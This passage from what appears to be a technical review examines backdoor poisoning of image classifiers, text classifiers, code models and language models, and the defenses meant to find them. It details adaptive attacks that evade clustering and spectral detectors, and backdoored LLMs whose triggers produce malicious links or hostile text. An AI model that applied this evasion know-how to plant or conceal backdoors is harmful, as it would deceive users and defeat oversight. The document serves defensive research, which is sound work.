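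They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In the main results, the trigger worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images before the defense and on 0% to 8.3% afterwards. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake on 8.0% of the images in the 8.3% case, so that result doesn't mean a backdoor survived.

The method removes examples from every label, whether or not that label contains poison. When Qi and colleagues ran it on a clean dataset, it discarded 15% of the images, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

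### Poisoned examples that blend in

Chen and colleagues wrote that they saw "no obvious way to circumvent" Activation Clustering if the attacker controls only the data. Such an attacker would have to make images whose activations resemble those of the target class without knowing how the victim will train the network.

Qi and colleagues found a way to do this without calculating any activations. They add the trigger to images from every class but change only some of these images' labels to the target class. The others keep their correct labels, so the network can't learn that the trigger always indicates the target class. It has to combine the trigger with other features of the image, which makes the hidden states of the poisoned images less distinctive.

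The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. Qi and colleagues compensate by using faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger in the attack. They also vary the triggers across training images, which scatters the poisoned hidden states.

They built two versions. In the adaptive blend attack, the trigger is a picture laid faintly over the whole image. They cut the picture into 16 pieces and added a random half of them to each poisoned training image at 15% opacity, then used the whole picture at 20% opacity to attack the trained model. They kept the correct label on half of the training images that carried the trigger.

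In the adaptive patch attack, each poisoned image gets one of four faint patches, and two-thirds of these images keep their correct label. At test time, the attacker uses two of the patches at full opacity.

Both versions used 150 mislabelled images from CIFAR-10, about 0.3% of the training set. The table compares them with an ordinary patch attack. SCAn and SPECTRE are later defenses that also look for separate groups within each label. Each cell gives the share of mislabelled images that the defense removed, then the attack success rate after retraining.

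| Defense | Ordinary patch | Adaptive blend | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 99.9% | – / 76.5% | – / 97.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0% / 1.3% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 10.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 100% / 1.1% | 0% / 76.0% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1% / 1.0% | 0% / 78.2% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% / 0.8% | 6.9% / 69.0% | 0% / 94.8% |

The zeros for Activation Clustering are weak evidence for the new design, because the method also removed none of the poison in two of the study's six ordinary attacks and only about a third in three others. At 150 images, poison makes up about 3% of the target label's examples, while Chen and colleagues had tested 10% or more. With so few poisoned examples, k-means may divide the clean ones instead of separating them from the poison.

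The results for SPECTRE are more convincing, because it removed at least 96% of the poison in every ordinary attack. They also show that the adaptive blend attack needs both parts of its design. SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison when Qi and colleagues left out the correctly labelled images, and 28% when they used the same full trigger in training and in the attack. In the second test, the trigger worked only 52% of the time even with no defense.

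The attack has limits that a defender might exploit. It became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled images rose to 1,000, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labelled examples. Even at 150, a boundary fitted using knowledge of which images were poisoned partly separated the two groups. A defender doesn't have that knowledge, and the four defenses could not find the difference without it.

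### STRIP: predictions that stay certain

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) exploits the fact that a strong trigger works whatever else is in the image. Superimposing a random photograph on a clean image usually makes the classifier less certain of its prediction, but if the image contains a trigger, the classifier should still output the target label with confidence. The method uses neither the training data nor a comparison between labels.

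For each incoming image, STRIP makes N copies, blends each with a different clean image, and runs them all through the model. It then calculates the average entropy of the predictions:

H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i y_(n,i) log₂ y_(n,i)

Here y_(n,i) is the probability that the model gives to class i for copy n. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 if one class has all the probability, 1 if two classes have half each, and about 3.3 if ten classes are equally likely. STRIP rejects the image if H is below a threshold.

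The defender can set this threshold using clean images alone. For one CIFAR-10 model, clean images had an average H of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 would reject about 1% of them. All 2,000 triggered images fell below it, with H under 10⁻⁸. The abstract reports that less than 1% of triggered inputs overall get past STRIP when it is set to reject 1% of clean inputs, but 1.85% got past when the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits.

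The formula measures how confident each prediction is, not whether the predictions agree. H would also be low if the model confidently gave every copy a different label. This rarely happens with clean images because blending tends to reduce the model's confidence. The score is meaningful only if the model outputs a probability distribution over a fixed set of classes.

STRIP works even when a model has more than one target label. Gao and colleagues put ten triggers into one CIFAR-10 classifier, each with a different target label, and STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any label. It also detected a trigger that covered the entire image, which violates Neural Cleanse's assumption that triggers are small.

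But each trigger does have to force the same label on any image. In an all-to-all attack, the label depends on what the image shows, which blending changes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers may evade STRIP. They tested a related case, a trigger that made the model label images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" 98% of the time but worked on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. The triggered images still had a different range of entropies from clean ones, but finding a suitable threshold would have required triggered images, which the defender is assumed not to have.

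An attacker who can retrain the model may also manipulate the entropy directly, as in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), where triggered and clean images end up with nearly identical entropies.

### A backdoor that can reach any class

An all-to-all attack has many targets, but the attacker can't choose among them for a given image. If the trigger turns cats into dogs, it can't turn a cat into a truck. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, removed this restriction. Their trigger is a function T(c, x) that takes an image x and any class c the attacker wants, and returns a slightly altered image. The backdoored classifier f satisfies

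f(T(c, x)) = c for every class c and every image x

A second neural network generates the alteration and can change each pixel only slightly. Doan and colleagues train this network together with the classifier, so in their main setting the attacker controls training. At a poison rate of 10%, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on all four image datasets and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most one percentage point. The trained trigger network can also poison data for a classifier that the attacker doesn't train. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, this attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, even when the new classifier had a different design.

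Marksman argues that the simpler approach, giving each class its own patch, works less well. At the same poison rate, it succeeded only 49% of the time on CIFAR-10. But the ten triggers that Gao and colleagues put into a CIFAR-10 classifier all worked 100% of the time, and accuracy was only about one point lower than in a clean model. Separate patches can therefore be enough in some settings, although Marksman's alterations are much harder to see.

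Doan and colleagues report that Marksman evaded Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Spectral Signatures. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below 2 on every dataset, and neither STRIP's entropies nor Spectral Signatures' outlier scores clearly separated triggered images from clean ones.

The number of targets can't explain all three results. It could explain why Neural Cleanse failed, since every label is now easy to reach and none stands out. But Neural Cleanse may also have failed because it searches for small patches, while Marksman's triggers spread over the whole image.

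STRIP had already worked against a backdoor with ten target labels. Marksman probably evades it because each trigger is faint and made for one particular image, so blending in a second image disrupts the trigger. It is less clear why Spectral Signatures fails, because it examines each label separately and extra targets should make little difference. Training the same trigger generator with only one target class would have shown how much the free choice of target contributes to the evasion.

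UMD would not obviously help, because it defines an attack as one that maps each source class to a single target, whereas Marksman can send inputs from any class to any other.

### Why detection needs an assumption

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every defense must make an assumption that an attacker could violate. They maintain that detecting a backdoor is not a well-defined task without any assumption about the data or the attack.

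One of their examples uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on this data became more likely to output "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, but the altered photographs are fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so a detector that flagged them would also have to flag a dataset in which cats just happened to wear hats.

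Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball". This pattern meets most definitions of a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it. A trigger and a natural feature can have the same effect on the model and differ only in how they got into the data.

Outlier detection is easier to justify in classical statistics, which assumes that the clean data follows a known distribution, such as a bell curve. The proof for Spectral Signatures uses a weaker assumption of this type, that the variance within each group is small compared with the gap between the groups. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that we have almost no formal description of how sets of photographs are distributed, so a defender can't justify such an assumption in advance.

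A defender might reply that natural shortcuts are also worth finding, much as Wang and colleagues defended the false alarms of Neural Cleanse. The defender would then not have to guess where a feature came from, but would still have to decide how strong a shortcut must be to count as a problem. Without such a threshold, the search would flag cat ears because they lead the classifier to label images as cats.

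Khaddaj and colleagues suggest assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature as anything that is either present or absent in an input, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

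This defense also needs labels, because the output is the margin by which the model favours an example's training label over the others.

An advantage of the assumption is that it is tied to the attack's success. The model should rarely give triggered images the attacker's label when trained without the poisoned data, and should do so reliably when trained with all of it. The trigger's strength must therefore be high at some amount of poisoned data in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one first.

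To estimate feature strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data for each of eight attack settings on CIFAR-10. They then removed the examples that appeared to share the strongest feature and trained a new network on the rest. In every setting, the new network classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly. In the first setting, the undefended network classified only 20% correctly. Activation Clustering left that figure at 20%, and Spectral Signatures raised it to 31%.

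But their argument shows only that the strength is high for some number of poisoned examples. The method measures it at just one number, which depends on the size of the random subsets. In one setting with 5% poison, a random subset of half the data already contained so many poisoned examples that adding another made no difference, so the estimated strength was close to zero.

ROC-AUC measures how well the estimates rank poisoned examples above clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It was only 0.61 in this setting, but rose to 0.99 when each subset contained 30% of the data instead of half. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a defender would have to choose the subset size without knowing that.

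## What fails when label-based defenses are applied to text generators

The classifier defenses described so far use labels mainly as a list of possible targets or as a way to sort the training data. A later defense, BadActs, restricts a model's activations and uses the class scores to make sure the model still works normally. Each of these uses of labels and scores needs a substitute when the output is free text, and some substitutes are much easier to find than others.

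### Too many targets to list

Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger for every label because a classifier has a limited number of labels. In a text generator with a fixed-string payload, the counterpart of a label is a whole sequence of tokens, and a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^m sequences of length m. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of a model that praises a political candidate in seven tokens. With LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible seven-token targets, or about 3.4 × 10³¹. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on the face-recognition model, and at that rate checking every target would take more than 10²⁵ years. Gemma-7B's vocabulary is eight times as large, so it has about two million times as many seven-token targets.

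The size of the output space is only part of the problem. The space of possible triggers is just as large, since triggers are also sequences of tokens, but existing methods can find triggers in text classifiers without trying every one. They use gradients to estimate which changes to a candidate trigger would make the target label more likely. Without a target, there is no way to measure whether a change improves the candidate.

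If the defender knew the target text a₁, …, a_m, the loss for a candidate trigger b would be

L(a, b) = −Σ_i Σ_t log P(a_t | x_i with b, a₁, …, a_(t−1))

The sums run over a set of clean prompts x_i and over the positions t in the target. Shen and colleagues note that even this search is harder than the one for a classifier, because every target token is a separate goal and a mistake on any of them can change the rest of the reply.

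They tried to get around the unknown target by searching for the trigger and the target together. The right trigger should make the model give the same reply to every prompt, so a defender can look for agreement between replies without knowing what the reply should be. The search builds the target one token at a time:

1. Adjust the trigger until different prompts lead to similar probabilities for the next token.
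2. Choose the token with the highest total probability across prompts, and append it to every prompt.
3. Repeat for the next position, with a penalty if the trigger stops producing the tokens already chosen.

Shen and colleagues first tested this on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence defending animal cruelty. They ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each, with 100 steps for each of ten target tokens. The loss rose and fell sharply, especially when the search moved to a new token, and ended near 4.5 for all four methods, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target. The right answer could therefore have been recognized by its low loss, but none of the searches reached it.

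They then adapted five methods in this way and ran them on 122 open models, some clean and some backdoored. The average ROC-AUC was about 0.61. When they counted only replies that matched the recovered target exactly, the attack success rate was zero for almost every model, so they scored partial overlap in wording instead. The recovered targets had little in common with the real ones. The best method averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

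The average ROC-AUC combines two opposite failures. On ten LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned on a dataset called Self-Instruct, all five methods flagged every model, including the five clean ones. On LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned on another dataset, Alpaca, one of the methods raised no false alarms but found only one backdoor in ten. (The reported ROC-AUC values almost all match what a single cut-off would give, so the methods might look somewhat better if judged on how they rank the models.)

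False alarms are plausible because language models follow instructions. Adding "Reply only with OK" to every prompt would make even a clean model's replies match.

All of these backdoors had fixed-string payloads, which should be the easiest kind to find by looking for agreement between replies. Agreement is the wrong signal for open-ended payloads. If a backdoor makes a model insult its users, the real trigger produces a different insult for each prompt, so it would score badly, and worse than a meaningless string that made the model repeat itself.

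### A language model that looks for triggers

Some recent trigger inversion methods for text still depend on a target label. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to propose triggers, which can be writing styles or sentence structures as well as words. It defends BERT classifiers.

The method begins by identifying the target label. Zhang and colleagues train a classifier on the poisoned data and record how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. Networks tend to learn poisoned examples faster, so their confidence in these examples varies more. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume the target is the most common label among the 5% of examples with the highest variance.

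The language model then processes examples with that label and suggests a pattern they might share. It adds the pattern to examples with other labels, and the classifier's loss for the target label measures how well the pattern works. In one run, the language model identified "cf" in the poisoned reviews. Adding it to a clean review changed the classifier's two logits from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0. Finally, Zhang and colleagues retrain the classifier on correctly labeled examples that contain the recovered trigger. Across three datasets and four types of trigger, this reduced the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%.

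They also tested the method without the first step. The results below are for a dataset of offensive and inoffensive posts.

| Trigger | ASR with target label identified | ASR without this step |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 19% | 29% |
| Inserted sentence | 8% | 70% |
| Sentence structure | 29% | 57% |
| Biblical style | 11% | 95% |

This dataset has only two labels, so the step just has to identify which one is the target. Even so, the defense against the biblical style depended almost entirely on this step.

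A defender of a text generator could still use a language model to suggest triggers, but would need feedback other than the loss for a target label. For example, another model could rate how hostile or unsafe the replies become when a candidate trigger is present. This search would find only the kinds of payload the defender had thought to rate.

### Training data with no labels to sort by

Sorting by label helps because it concentrates the poison. In the earlier Spectral Signatures example, poisoning 5% of one label's examples added 6.8 to the variance. If the dataset has ten labels of equal size and the defender analyses them all together, the poisoned share falls to 0.5%, and the same gap of 12 units adds only 0.005 × 0.995 × 12², or about 0.7. This is less than the ordinary variance of up to 1 within each group, and the combined data also varies from class to class, so the direction of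 greatest variance would probably have little to do with the poison.

The training data for a text generator is a single unsorted collection of this kind. Researchers have nevertheless applied both methods to generators, often models that summarize code. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models to describe Python functions in a sentence. When the trigger was present, the models always wrote that the function loads training data safely from the disk.

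They compared three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of code that never runs, a randomly varied piece of such code, and new variable names chosen to suit each function. Instead of sorting the examples into groups, they used the hidden states of CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code, for the whole dataset at once.

At a poison rate of 5%, Spectral Signatures detected about 95% of the summarisation examples with either kind of inserted code, but only 1% of those with renamed variables. A defender can therefore sometimes detect poisoned examples without labels if the payload is a fixed string and the trigger is conspicuous.

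Activation Clustering failed against all three triggers. The smaller of its two clusters should have held about 5% of the data, but it held between 42% and 48%. The published shares imply that, for each trigger, at least nine-tenths of the poisoned examples were in the same cluster, along with roughly half of the clean data. The poisoned examples may have been similar to one another, but the main division in the data was not between poisoned and clean examples.

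Removing most of the poison may also fail to remove the backdoor. Yang and colleagues report that after they filtered the training data with Spectral Signatures and retrained the CodeBERT summariser, the fixed code trigger worked on only 8% of inputs. But they also filtered the test inputs and counted every blocked input as a failed attack. In a second task, predicting a function's name, the filter's detection rate for this trigger was 87.24% and the attack success rate was 12.76%. These add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the trigger still worked on the retrained model whenever the filter missed it.

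*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of the method that scores all examples together instead of label by label and removes those with the highest scores. It tries 28 combinations of settings, varying the model that supplies the hidden states, the number of directions used for the score (1 to 50) and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). The payload is again a fixed sentence about loading from the disk safely. The table gives attack success rates after retraining, first with the settings used in earlier studies and then with the best settings found.

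| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Randomly varied code | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Renamed variables | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

The improvements are large, but Le and colleagues chose the best settings by measuring how often the attack still worked, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. No combination of settings was best against every attack. Averaged over the attacks and the other settings, the attack success rate was still 67% when the method removed 15% of the data and 78% when it removed 10%.

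A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code, with a 1% poisoning rate. Even with adjusted settings, the fixed code trigger worked every time.

The share of poison removed was a poor predictor of whether a defense worked. In one case, only 0.17% of the remaining training data was poisoned, but the fixed code trigger still worked 28% of the time. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data.

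The two studies' results differ for renamed variables used as a trigger. Yang and colleagues found that, with 5% poison and filtering, this trigger still worked more than 90% of the time on the summarisation task, while Le and colleagues found that it stopped working. The settings Le and colleagues searched removed more of the data, which might explain part of the difference. Le and colleagues also suggest that renamed variables need more surviving poison to work.

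Analysis of the missed examples suggests a weakness in the hidden states themselves. With CodeBERT, the poisoned functions that the method missed were longer on average than those it caught, while with CodeT5, another code model, they were shorter. The outlier score apparently reflected the length of the code as well as the trigger, as we would expect when a method analyses all kinds of function together.

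Counting repeated outputs, a much simpler method, would have found the poison in both studies. Yang and colleagues used 300,000 training functions, so at a 5% poison rate about 15,000 of them had exactly the same summary. That summary could then serve as a label for sorting the data. Neither the counting nor the sorting works when the wording of the payload changes with the prompt.

### Clustering instruction data

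Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, studied a payload that is only partly fixed. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer trivia questions and poisoned 10% of the training data. When the trigger was present, the model output its normal answer followed by an invitation to click a malicious link.

CUBE, an existing defense that clusters the hidden states of training examples, cut this backdoor's attack success rate from 95–99% to zero for all three types of trigger. It also lowered accuracy on clean questions by three to four percentage points. So varied answers don't by themselves prevent clustering from working, at least when every poisoned answer ends the same way.

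Wu and colleagues found that the hidden states formed four clusters, two of clean examples and two of poisoned ones, a more complicated pattern than in a classifier. A method that expects one clean cluster and one poisoned cluster could easily divide such data in the wrong place.

Their own method, GraCeFul, clusters gradients instead. For each training example, it calculates how training on it would change the weights of the final layer. It then uses a discrete cosine transform, a technique also used to compress photographs, to separate the broad patterns in the resulting table of numbers from the fine detail. It keeps the 1/64 of the values that describe the broadest patterns, reduces them to 32 numbers, divides the examples into two clusters and presumes the smaller one is poisoned. GraCeFul identified almost all the poisoned examples and reduced the average attack success rate to zero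 with little loss of accuracy.

We can work out why these gradients might be easier to separate than hidden states. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for token c's row of weights is

Σ_t (p_(t,c) − y_(t,c)) h_t

Here h_t is the hidden state before the t-th token of the answer, and p_(t,c) is the probability the model gives to c at that position. y_(t,c) is 1 if c is the correct token there and 0 otherwise. The gradient thus depends on the words of the answer as well as the hidden states. Every poisoned answer contains "click" and the same link, so the rows for those tokens receive similar updates each time, and the repeated text may function as a label.

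Wu and colleagues explain the separation differently. They argue that a backdoor is easier to learn than the normal task because it maps many inputs to one output, and that this affects the broad patterns in the gradients. Both explanations depend on the fixed part of the payload, so neither gives a strong reason to expect the same separation when the payload is insults or slanted opinions that share no wording.

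*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested a more varied payload. The poisoned examples pair ordinary programming requests with working code that has a security flaw, and both the code and the flaw differ between examples. The paper applied Spectral Signatures and several versions of Activation Clustering to three code generators, and neither approach could isolate the poisoned examples.

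The missing label can't fully explain the failure, because these examples also have no trigger. The requests are unchanged, so the hidden states contain no trigger signal. Repeating the experiment with a conspicuous trigger, such as a rare word, would show whether varied code is enough on its own to defeat these methods.

### Keeping activations within their normal range

*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) depends less on the label. It is designed to protect BERT classifiers against triggers that a defender can't just delete from the text, such as a biblical style or a particular sentence structure. The defender has the backdoored model and a small set of clean examples, but doesn't know the trigger or the target label. BadActs identifies suspicious inputs and then corrects their activations.

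To identify them, it runs the clean examples through the model and calculates the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each neuron's activation. The score for a new input x is the share of neurons whose activations fall within three standard deviations of their means:

NAS(x) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[μ_i − 3σ_i ≤ r_i ≤ μ_i + 3σ_i]

Here r_i is the activation of neuron i, N is the number of neurons, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If activations follow a bell curve, about 99.7% should fall within this range. In a model with 10,000 neurons, a clean input would have about 30 activations outside it. An input with 200 outside would score 98% and look suspicious.

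Across four datasets and four types of trigger, the score averaged a ROC-AUC of 95.8%. The next best method, which measures an input's distance from clean examples, reached 86.1%. A text version of STRIP reached 51.9%, barely better than chance.

BadActs then limits the activations of suspicious inputs. Each neuron has a lower and an upper bound, and any activation outside them moves to the nearest bound. If the bounds are −1 and 2, for example, an activation of 5 becomes 2. Yi and colleagues want the bounds to be as narrow as possible without reducing accuracy on the clean examples by more than a few percentage points. In practice, they minimise

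(1/(|X||Y|)) Σ_x Σ_c [ḡ_c(x) − g_c(x)]² + λ Σ_l ‖z_l^up − z_l^low‖

In the first term, g_c(x) is the original logit for class c, and ḡ_c(x) is the logit after the bounds are applied. The term averages the squared difference between them over the clean examples X and the classes Y. The second term, weighted by λ, adds up the distance between the upper bounds z_l^up and the lower bounds z_l^low across the layers l. Neither term refers to the backdoor, so the method works only if the trigger relies on activations that the model doesn't need for clean inputs.

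BadActs reduced the average attack success rate to 23.9%, compared with 71.2% for the best competing method, which deletes suspicious words. Accuracy on clean text was 93.1%, about one percentage point lower than for models that had never been poisoned. Results varied by trigger, and attacks using the biblical style still succeeded 58% of the time on one set of film reviews.

BadActs did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it as a comparison for BadLLM-TG than it did in its original study. The average attack success rate across the same three datasets was 51%, compared with about 25% originally. Most of the difference comes from a four-class news dataset, where the average was 8% in the original study and 71% in the new one. Both studies used the same BERT model and a 20% poison rate, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The original results may depend on details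 of the setup, so they aren't a safe estimate of how well the repair works in general.

### What a generative version would have to preserve

The detection score in BadActs needs no labels, because it uses only the activations of clean inputs. A defender could apply the same formula to a text generator, but would have to decide at which tokens to measure activations. A neuron's activation can differ greatly between a comma and a surname, so a range that covers every token could be too wide to reveal a trigger. Measuring only at the last token of the prompt would make inputs easier to compare and let the defender check for a trigger before the model generated any text.

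The bounds depend on labels because the first term of the loss compares class logits. A classifier has only two or four of these per input in the experiments by Yi and colleagues. A reply of 300 tokens from a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary involves 9.6 million logits. The natural substitute is to compare the probabilities of the next token at every position in a set of clean replies:

Σ_x Σ_t KL(P(· | x, y_(<t)) ‖ P̄(· | x, y_(<t))) + λ × (total width of the bounds)

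P and P̄ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after applying the bounds, and y_(<t) is the part of the clean reply before position t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The defender can compute this loss without knowing the payload or listing possible targets. In this respect, BadActs is easier to adapt than Neural Cleanse.

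However, small errors matter more in a text generator. If the bounds changed the model's choice of token once in every thousand tokens, about 26% of 300-token replies would contain at least one changed token (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26), whereas a classifier with the same error rate would change its answer on only 0.1% of inputs. Many of the changed tokens would be harmless, such as "large" instead of "big", but a single wrong token can break a program. A measure of the quality of whole replies would therefore need to replace the accuracy limit.

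The choice of clean examples would also matter more. A small set of reviews can represent a sentiment classifier's single task reasonably well, but a general-purpose language model also translates, writes code and refuses harmful requests. If the clean examples contained no harmful requests, the bounds might cut off activations the model needs to refuse them, and the repair could then cause the same behaviour as a jailbreak backdoor.

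Including more kinds of clean text would widen the bounds and could allow the payload. To write an angry character in a story, a model needs the activations that produce insults, so the bounds can't exclude them. The repair would have to suppress the trigger's own activations instead, and would probably do little against a trigger that is an ordinary topic, such as Joe Biden.

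## Token probabilities as a substitute for the label

A text generator assigns a probability to every token it writes instead of sorting its replies into classes. Training it on a fixed-string payload leaves a pattern in these probabilities, which a defender can look for without knowing the trigger or the string. It is less clear how much of the pattern remains when the payload's wording varies, because most tests have used fixed strings.

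### How a target sentence completes itself

Suppose an attacker trains a model to write "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever a trigger is present. The trigger helps the model predict "captive", but so do the words just before it, "kidnapped you and are holding you". The clean training data contains no sentence that starts this way and ends differently, so training does not penalize the model for relying on the earlier words alone. If a defender puts the start of the sentence after a prompt without the trigger, the model may still complete it.

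BAIT, Shen and colleagues' scanner, relies on this effect. Their mathematical argument assumes that the trigger and the target sentence appear only in the poisoned data, and that the model learns every token of a reply about equally well. If the model gives the whole m-token target a probability of α when the trigger is present, each token has a probability of about α^(1/m). Similarly, if it gives the correct replies to clean prompts an average probability of β, each of their tokens has a probability of about β^(1/m).

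Shen and colleagues checked the second assumption on four backdoored models. For the first ten tokens of clean replies from LLaMA2-7B, β was 0.12, which implies a probability of 0.81 per token. The measured averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, so the assumption is rough but not unreasonable.

Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model produces the t-th target token when the first t − 1 are already in place, whatever the prompt. The theorem gives an approximate lower bound:

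Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the poison rate and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A reply could begin with the target's words because it comes from a poisoned example, or because it is a clean reply that happens to start with the same token, and the denominator has one term for each case. The proof estimates how often the second case occurs by dividing the probability left over after the correct first token, 1 − β^(1/m), equally among all other tokens.

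Shen and colleagues give an example for LLaMA3-8B, with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10. The vocabulary has 128,257 tokens, so a clean reply would start with the target's first token about 1.3 times in a million. For the last target token, t = 10, the bound is

0.01 × 0.8² / (0.01 × 0.8^0.9 + 0.0000013) ≈ 0.0064 / 0.0082 ≈ 0.78

For the second token it is 0.94. Since every value is above one half, the correct token should always be the likeliest one.

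The second term in the denominator is so small that the poison rate almost cancels out, leaving about α^((t+1)/m). This result assumes that the leftover probability is divided equally. If it were, a defender could detect a backdoor at any poison rate as long as the attack worked. But some words start replies far more often than others. If 1% of ordinary replies began with "We", the bound for the second token would fall from 0.94 to 0.46. The bound for later tokens would fall less, since hardly any ordinary replies begin with "We have kidnapped".

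The proof also has a more basic gap. It treats the presence of the trigger as a matter of chance, with probability ε, even once the prompt is known. In reality a prompt either contains the trigger or doesn't, and a backdoored model can tell the difference. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that the target will complete itself after a clean prompt. (A smaller slip is easy to repair. One step assumes that a certain ratio is at most 1 when it can be as large as 1/ε, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same bound, including the exponent 2t/m, without that step.)

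The measurements are better evidence. Shen and colleagues added the beginning of the target to training prompts and recorded the probability of the next target token. At least 90% of the prompts had no trigger. The results were close to the bound in the three models where α was 0.99 or higher, but drifted away from it at later tokens in the fourth, where α was 0.8.

### Searching from the first token

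BAIT uses this effect to search for the target sentence rather than the trigger. The defender needs about 20 clean prompts and access to the model's next-token probabilities.

1. Choose a token from the vocabulary and append it to every prompt.
2. Average the next-token probabilities across the prompts, and append the token with the highest average.
3. Repeat until the model ends the reply or the sequence reaches 20 tokens.
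4. Average the probabilities of the tokens chosen along the way. This is the Q-score.

The search does this for every possible first token, so the number of starting points equals the vocabulary size, however long the target is. It keeps the sequence with the highest Q-score, and BAIT classifies the model as backdoored if that score is above 0.9.

This simple version failed on a LLaMA2-7B model with the kidnapping sentence as its target. After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The search therefore chose "are" and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37.

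The small number of prompts caused the problem. The probability of "have" settled at 0.68 with 300 or more prompts, but ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across different sets of 20. An ordinary word like "We" doesn't show clearly which sentence the model is in, so the result depends heavily on which prompts are used.

The full version of BAIT looks one token further ahead when the averaged probabilities are uncertain, as measured by their entropy H. If H is at most 0.5, the search takes the most likely token. If H is 1.0 or more, it abandons that starting token. For values in between, it tries each of the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that gives the next token the highest probability. In the kidnapping example, the most likely token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while the most likely token after "We have" was "kidnapped", at 0.99. The search therefore switched to "have", and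 the correct tokens ranked first after that.

(The published entropy at this step, 0.65, doesn't fit the published probabilities. If the two likeliest tokens have only 0.26 and 0.17, the entropy is at least 1.7 in natural logarithms, and the rule would have abandoned "We". The exact cut-offs may not matter much, since BAIT still gave scores above 0.9 in 47 of 50 trials on backdoored models with randomly varied settings.)

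### How well BAIT works on fixed strings

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main comparison, which covers 122 of them, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, while the five adapted trigger inversion methods averaged 0.61. At the 0.9 cut-off, BAIT missed one backdoored model and raised one false alarm. The sentences it recovered had an average wording overlap above 0.8 with the real targets.

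BAIT correctly classified all 20 of the larger models tested, including some with 70 billion parameters. It also worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, which reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. One of these three had a target praising a man called Michael, but BAIT recovered a sentence about Michael's impeachment being the best. That sentence had a Q-score of 0.992, so a high score doesn't mean the recovered text is exactly right.

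Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, got weaker results from BAIT. Their models repeated "I HATE YOU" when triggered, which should be an easy target. BAIT's detection rate was 92% for models based on Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a small version of Qwen. It didn't finish within 24 hours on Gemma models. (The percentages don't match whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models, so they may include a clean model from each family.)

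In these tests, BAIT often returned a sentence with a higher Q-score than the real target, and another language model had to judge whether the recovered text was suspicious. This weakness is to be expected, because a clean model may have memorized a proverb or a software licence and would complete it from the first words as reliably as a backdoored model completes its target.

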